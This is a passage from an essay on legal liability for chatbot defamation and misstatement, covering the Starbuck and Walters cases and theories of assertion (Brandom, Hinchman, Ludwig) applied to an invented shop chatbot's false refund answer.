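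The suit is about 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations that Starbuck had raped a minor, stalked several women, been convicted of violating a restraining order and shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true.

Some of Starbuck's most striking allegations rest on what Google's AI generated about itself. Its output included a count of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him, and a description of a "deliberate, engineered bias" intended to damage people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out that Starbuck is asking the court to believe an AI he calls a constant source of falsehoods.

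The judge let both allegations stand because disregarding them would have required an inference in Google's favour, which a court can't draw on a motion to dismiss. It was at least possible that the AI tracks its users, had counted them correctly and had not been manipulated by Starbuck. The figure also helped Starbuck show publication, because it allowed the court to infer that other people had seen at least some of the 22 outputs.

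Both admissions are probably hallucinations. A chatbot does not normally have access to its makers' motives or to a count of the people who received a particular kind of falsehood, and it can make up an exact number as easily as any other false detail. The court left this for discovery, when Google's records should help to settle it. Starbuck's better evidence of publication may be two people who approached him in 2025 about what Google's AI had told them. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed that he had joined the Capitol riot. His lawyers still have to identify them, and conceded that this could be a problem.

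### Why Walters did not help Google

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but the judge gave several reasons for not following it. The Georgia court had considered whether Riehl actually believed the output, whereas Delaware law asks only whether a recipient would understand a statement as defamatory. Cason had also waited until after discovery to decide what a reasonable reader would think, when she knew who had read the output and which warnings he had seen. The Delaware court did not yet have such evidence. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its product could hallucinate, but Starbuck alleged that Google had designed its AI to defame him and had ignored warnings about it.

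Google asked the court to consider its disclaimers. The judge declined, because Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit. The judge therefore could not tell how they were worded, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. The ruling does not reject disclaimers as a defence, and Google can raise them again with evidence.

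The court also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory at all, so *Starbuck* is not authority for the proposition that chatbots can defame people. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge expressly took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable in what the opinion calls "murky waters".

### Bringing actual malice home

*New York Times v. Sullivan* established that a claimant must prove that the individuals responsible for a publication had actual malice. The newspaper had printed an advertisement with errors that articles in its own archive would have revealed, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that having those articles on file did not prove that the newspaper knew of the errors. A claimant therefore can't prove actual malice by combining what different parts of a company know.

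Walters argued that, for chatbots, the rule would amount to immunity for automating. He said that people at a newspaper in 1964 handled everything that went into print, while OpenAI says that people can't feasibly review every output. On this view, a company would be less likely to be held liable if it reviewed less of what its product generates.

That is a real weakness in the rule, but it doesn't quite amount to immunity. An employee who knows that the model keeps making a particular false accusation, and could do something about it, seems close enough to an editor who lets a known falsehood run again. The Delaware judge described a similar possibility, in which Starbuck's letters identified the same false claims and reached the people who police the AI's outputs, and those people did nothing. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. The judge would not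 assume that the legal department had no responsibility for outputs, since managing such a product is "certainly a team effort". Starbuck will eventually have to prove what particular people at Google knew.

The court also gave weight to Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had invented its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. This reasoning is much less convincing, because a reporter who invents a source knows it is invented, whereas a model may invent one without anyone knowing.

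### Liability after a warning

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argues that once someone shows a company that its model is generating a specific false accusation against them, the company has reason to know the accusation is false. If it then fails to take reasonable steps to block the accusation and the model generates it again, a court could find actual malice. He compares these steps to the filters that AI companies already use to block other kinds of output. For private claimants, he would also allow negligence claims about a product's design, for instance if a developer fails to check whether the quotations its model generates really exist.

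Complaints are more useful for showing fault in a chatbot case than in a newspaper case. As Quinn Emanuel notes, courts usually judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint about a published article comes too late to show what the editor knew when it ran. But a chatbot publishes again each time someone asks the question, so a complaint about one answer can help show what the company knew before the next. Starbuck's second letter arrived two days before the first output he is suing over.

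The main objection is that a developer cannot simply delete a false statement from a model the way a website can take down a page. A model contains no stored sentence that says Walters is an embezzler. It composes each reply afresh from billions of numerical settings. A filter for the exact words would miss a paraphrase, and a filter for the name would also block true statements and anyone else with the same name. White wrote that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" in which a model might go wrong. Starbuck's 22 outputs show the difficulty, since a developer could not predict an invented shooting from a letter about invented assault allegations.

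I would not expect this to defeat the proposal, because Volokh asks for reasonable steps and not perfect ones.

A company could run a second check on any reply that mentions the complainant together with a crime, and hold back those that no source supports. Aesthetify's filter for the word "specialist" was a crude version of this. Complaints about true statements are a harder problem. A denial doesn't prove that an accusation is false, and if the company blocks everything that anyone disputes, people with real convictions could have them removed from the chatbot's replies. Invented lawsuits and convictions are easier to deal with, because the company can ask for a case number or search court records.

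*Walters* did not test any of this. OpenAI first heard of the error when Walters sued, and it says in its memorandum that there is no evidence ChatGPT ever repeated the error, even when Riehl and Walters tried to make it do so.

A federal case in Illinois may provide a better test. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the claims of James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that the Wikipedia article it cited for the life sentence contained no such claim. Judge Thomas M. Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. On 14 October, Keene filed an amended complaint alleging that AI Overviews continued to make false claims about him until at least late September, long after he told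 Google they were wrong. One from June 2026 still described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. If he can prove this, Google will have to explain why it failed for more than a year to stop its product from repeating the same false claim.

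## Who, if anyone, asserts what a chatbot says

The chatbot of Marram Lighting, the invented shop, displayed a message saying that Dana had 60 days to return a lamp. The shop may have told her something false, or it may have told her nothing and only provided a faulty machine. She might recover her $150 either way, but her grounds for complaint would differ, as would the role of a disclaimer. Philosophers use theories of assertion to examine this difference.

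### Commitment and assurance

The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it. If a shop assistant tells Dana she has 60 days and Dana asks how he knows, he must point to the policy or take the claim back. An assertion also licenses other people to repeat it. Dana can tell her business partner that they have 60 days and, if the partner doubts it, refer the partner to the shop.

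Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, contrasts Brandom's account with an older idea associated with Charles Sanders Peirce, that asserting a claim means making oneself liable if it is false. Shapiro finds Brandom's account more defensible. It is also more useful here, because Peirce's comes close to reducing the question of who asserts a chatbot's statement to the question of who is legally liable for it.

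In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran argues that a friend's word that it is raining gives a listener a different kind of reason for belief than evidence such as a wet umbrella. In his view, the friend's word is a reason because the friend has freely and openly assumed responsibility for the truth of the statement.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the same act as an invitation. The speaker intends the listener to gain a reason for belief just by recognising that she is offering one. If a man needs the time and disregards a woman's answer, he slights her, unless he doubts only her watch, having seen her bang it against a lamp-post. If he overhears her telling someone else the time, he can disregard it without slighting her. Hinchman accepts something close to Brandom's formula, but adds that the teller owes this responsibility to the person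 told.

That addition suits Dana's complaint, because the chatbot was answering her. Brandom's notion of commitment better fits the complaint of Peter Lund, the glassmaker whom the same chatbot falsely linked to a fraud conviction, because anyone can challenge a claim and ask for the reasons behind it.

Brandom's account requires a speaker who can recognise a challenge and respond with reasons. Moran and Hinchman's requires a speaker who addresses a listener and is free to give or withhold their word. Neither account requires speakers to believe what they say, because liars also make assertions and give assurances.

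### The argument that the deployer asserts

A chatbot does not obviously meet these requirements, but the company behind it might. The argument runs:

1. An assertion needs someone who is answerable for its truth.
2. The chatbot cannot be answerable.
3. The deployer presents the chatbot as speaking for it.
4. So the deployer asserts what the chatbot outputs.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises identify the best candidate for who makes the assertion if there is one, but don't rule out that there is none. Nickel proposed an early version of the argument in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013) and allowed for this possibility. He places responsibility for machine speech with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

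Commitment and assurance theories both assume the first premise, that an assertion needs someone answerable for it. People who doubt this tend to emphasise how listeners acquire knowledge. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes the question of why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both. However, the airport is answerable for both announcements, so the example doesn't show that there can be an assertion for which no one is answerable. A better test would be a loudspeaker still running in an abandoned terminal. Its announcements might happen to be accurate, but it's hard to see whose word a listener would be taking.

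On the second premise, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it interacts with. Models tuned for accuracy may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024) say in *Chatting with Bots* that a speaker is open to sanction when listeners track its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Training on human feedback may make a chatbot sensitive in this way. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, or that anything can be bad for them as a result. They compare such chatbots to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors, which responds to complaints without being punished.

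Williams and Bayne object that this is too all-or-nothing. They argue that a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is partway to making an assertion. Chatbots can give reasons for their claims and retract those claims when challenged, so Williams and Bayne call them "proto-asserters". Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller had already used a halfway category, "quasi-testimony", in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2018). They wrote that machine assertion differed from human assertion partly because it was scripted, never playful and tied to one context, but none of this is true of current chatbots.

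The point about sanctions has held up better. It depends only on the chatbot's inability to bear responsibility. Marram's chatbot can generate an apology to Dana, but it loses nothing by apologizing. Even if it is a proto-asserter, it cannot bear the responsibility she wants someone to take.

### Whether the chatbot speaks for the shop

Nickel supports the third premise by separating a sentence's content from its force (its standing as a statement, promise or question). The machine can compose the content, while the force comes from the company. In his analogy, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy whole wheat flour. She chooses the brand, but he is responsible for the purchase. Eleven years before *Moffatt*, Nickel imagined a system that sells airline tickets at outdated prices and an airline that then disowns the agreements.

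He expected the law to partly settle when a computer speaks, and for whom. If he is right, rulings like *Moffatt*, which treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, help to make a company's chatbot something that customers can take as the company's word, rather than just recognising that it already was.

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* sets stricter conditions, modelled on the spokesperson. The principal, the person or group being represented, must authorise the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the practice and know about the authorisation. Marram seems to meet these conditions by putting the chatbot on its site under the shop's own name. Green and Michel's *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) treats such machines as proxies for their human creators. But the engineers who built Marram's chatbot know nothing about the shop's refunds, so the chatbot is more plausibly the shop's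 proxy than the developer's.

Williams and Bayne, drawing on Butlin and Viebahn, point out a flaw in the comparison with a spokesperson. A spokesperson who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion, while one who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks. A chatbot fits neither description, because it has no script and, under the second premise, cannot assert anything itself.

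The best reply is probably to drop the claim that the chatbot resembles a person. Ludwig explains that communities also give objects functions by agreeing to treat them in a certain way, which is how a piece of paper becomes a $20 bill. In the same way, a shop and its customers could treat the chatbot's answers as the shop's own statements. Ludwig does not make this argument, and his spokesperson has to be an agent, but the deployer's responsibility doesn't seem to depend on whether the chatbot is one.

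### A sentence nobody at the company believed

Nobody at Marram believed that customers had 60 days, and nobody saw the sentence before Dana did, so it seems odd to say that the shop asserted it.

This seems less odd when compared with how groups speak. Ludwig points out that a principal may be asleep, or even dead, when the spokesperson speaks. He also describes a chess club that votes on whether the library is central enough, free at a convenient time and well enough equipped for its Friday meetings. A different third of the members doubts each condition, so each passes by two to one, and the club announces that the library meets all three, although no member believes this. Ludwig considers the announcement sincere because the members are jointly committed to acting on it. In the chapter *Group Assertion*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey likewise argues that a group can assert something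 that no individual asserts.

But Marram never adopted a 60-day policy, whereas the chess club did vote. This is a difficulty on Ludwig's account, because he thinks that when spokespeople choose their own words, the principal asserts only the gist of what it authorised and can disavow the rest. His example is Sean Spicer, President Trump's press secretary, who said that Hitler had not used chemical weapons. Nobody took the administration to be committed to that. Marram authorised its chatbot to convey a 14-day policy, and the output contradicted it. If the shop can disavow every such output, the spokesperson model makes it responsible for its chatbot's correct answers but not for its hallucinations.

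I think the argument holds because Dana had no way to know that the answer departed from the policy. Under the agency-law doctrine of apparent authority, a business is, roughly, bound by a human representative if it led an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative had the power to act for it. Something similar can hold for assurances. By inviting customers to ask the chatbot about refunds, Marram vouches for the answers in advance, much as someone might sign a blank cheque. This may be unwise, but people can make unwise commitments. The shop can correct the 60 days for future customers, but it can't undo the assurance after Dana has relied on it.

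This also helps answer an objection based on the Hangzhou case. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Hinchman defends, compared giving one's word about a fact with making a promise. Based on that comparison, one could object that Marram never expressed a will to vouch for the 60 days, just as the Hangzhou company never expressed a will to pay Liang. But Marram invited questions about its refunds, and the Hangzhou company had done nothing comparable for offers of compensation.

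Marram does not gain grounds for the chatbot's outputs by vouching for them in advance. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) makes the general point that accepting responsibility for a claim is separate from having grounds for it. On Brandom's account, Marram has done wrong by committing itself to a claim it cannot defend.

### The wrong station clock

The rival view is that nobody asserted anything, and that Marram's chatbot was a faulty instrument, like a station clock that runs ten minutes slow. If a passenger misses her train because of the clock, no one told her the time, but the railway may owe her compensation if it neglected the clock.

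The legal scholar Salib reaches a similar conclusion about constitutional free speech. When a system like ChatGPT generates text, "no one thereby communicates", because its makers designed it to produce almost any message and have not endorsed the particular one it produces. This argument is persuasive for a general-purpose assistant, but less so for a chatbot that a shop installed to explain its own terms.

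Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also separates responsibility for a product from responsibility for each sentence. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns from its owner. He thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible if this Alexa wrongly reported that the sun was shining, although Amazon could be liable for a defective device if such errors continued. He distinguishes this legal responsibility from what a speaker owes to a particular listener. Yet he accepts that Amazon must answer to a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks. A question about Marram's refunds seems closer to the chocolate order than to the weather report.

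Löhr finds the clock view inadequate because he thinks we can't make sense of conversations with chatbots without talking about commitments. He would rather broaden the idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot itself. That might describe the conversation better, but it would give Dana a claim against something that cannot pay her and does not care whether she is angry.

The clock view exposes a weakness in the argument from invitation. Railways also invite passengers to rely on their clocks, so an invitation to rely cannot be enough to make a display the company's own statement. The subject matter seems to make the difference. A departure board showing that the 12:10 leaves from platform 4 is as automatic as the clock, but it describes what the railway is going to do. If the board is wrong, a passenger who waits at platform 4 can fairly complain that the railway told her to. Marram likewise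 sets its own refund period.

A finding of liability doesn't show which of the two views is right, because a company can be negligent on either. A railway that ignores reports of a slow clock is careless, and so is a shop that never checks what its chatbot tells customers. A successful defence doesn't show that nobody asserted anything, either. If Marram took every reasonable precaution, it may owe Dana no damages, but it may still have told her something false and owe her a correction.

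A ruling for the claimant doesn't settle who, if anyone, asserted what a chatbot said, even though negligent misrepresentation requires a "representation" and defamation a statement. The law sometimes treats one thing as another for practical reasons. Ludwig mentions that in some places an adopted child receives a new birth certificate listing the adoptive parents as the birth parents. A court could similarly attribute a chatbot's output to a company. OLG Hamm's holding that a company's "conduct" includes what it does by technical means is a poor test of assertion, since it would apply equally to a neglected clock. The actual malice rule in *Starbuck* is no better, since it depends on what responsible individuals knew, and a company can give its word without any of them knowing that it is false.

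### The same sentence from four sources

The false sentence "You can return any lamp within 60 days" could reach Dana in four ways:

| Source | Deployer view | Clock view | What a disclaimer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static page on Marram's site | Marram asserts it | Marram asserts it | "Errors possible" only warns |
| Marram employee | Marram asserts it through the employee | The same | "I may be wrong" only warns |
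| Marram's chatbot | Marram asserts it | Nobody does; Marram supplied a faulty tool | "Answers may be wrong" only warns |
| General-purpose assistant with a disclaimer | Not Marram; at most the developer | Nobody does | Probably withdraws any assurance about Marram's terms |

The static page causes some trouble for the clock view. Suppose a web designer typed 60 instead of 14. Nobody at the shop believed the sentence or meant to publish it, yet most people would agree that Marram had told customers they had 60 days. So the clock view has to rely on the lack of a human author rather than the lack of belief at the company. Williams and Bayne give this some support with their example of ants that happen to trace a true sentence in the sand, which nobody has asserted. But a chatbot differs from the ants because a company put it there to answer customers' questions.

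The main difference between the employee and the chatbot is that the employee's own credibility suffers if he is wrong. He can also check the policy if Dana asks whether he is sure. Because Marram gave him the job of dealing with customers, it is committed to his answer even if he is wrong.

Marram could use a disclaimer to withdraw the chatbot's assurance as well as to warn customers about errors. Hinchman notes that a speaker can assert something while preventing the listener from treating it as an act of telling, and so avoid being accountable to that listener. Marram would have to state clearly that the chatbot does not speak for the shop and that customers should rely only on the policy page. "Answers may be wrong" does not do this. An employee who says "I may be wrong, but I think it's 60 days" has still given Dana an answer on the shop's behalf, though a less confident one. A full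 withdrawal would also conflict with the reason for having the chatbot. If the site prominently invites customers to ask about refunds but disowns the answers in small print, a customer could reasonably go by the invitation. On the clock view, there is no assurance to withdraw, and the notice works like a sign on a clock that is due for repair.

A general-purpose assistant never had authority to speak for Marram, so its output cannot be Marram's assertion. The developer may vouch for the assistant's overall quality, but that is closer to guaranteeing a product than to asserting what it says about lamps. The developer can therefore use a notice telling Dana to check important answers to withdraw any assurance she might have taken from this answer. OpenAI did so more plainly in the messages Riehl saw in *Walters*.
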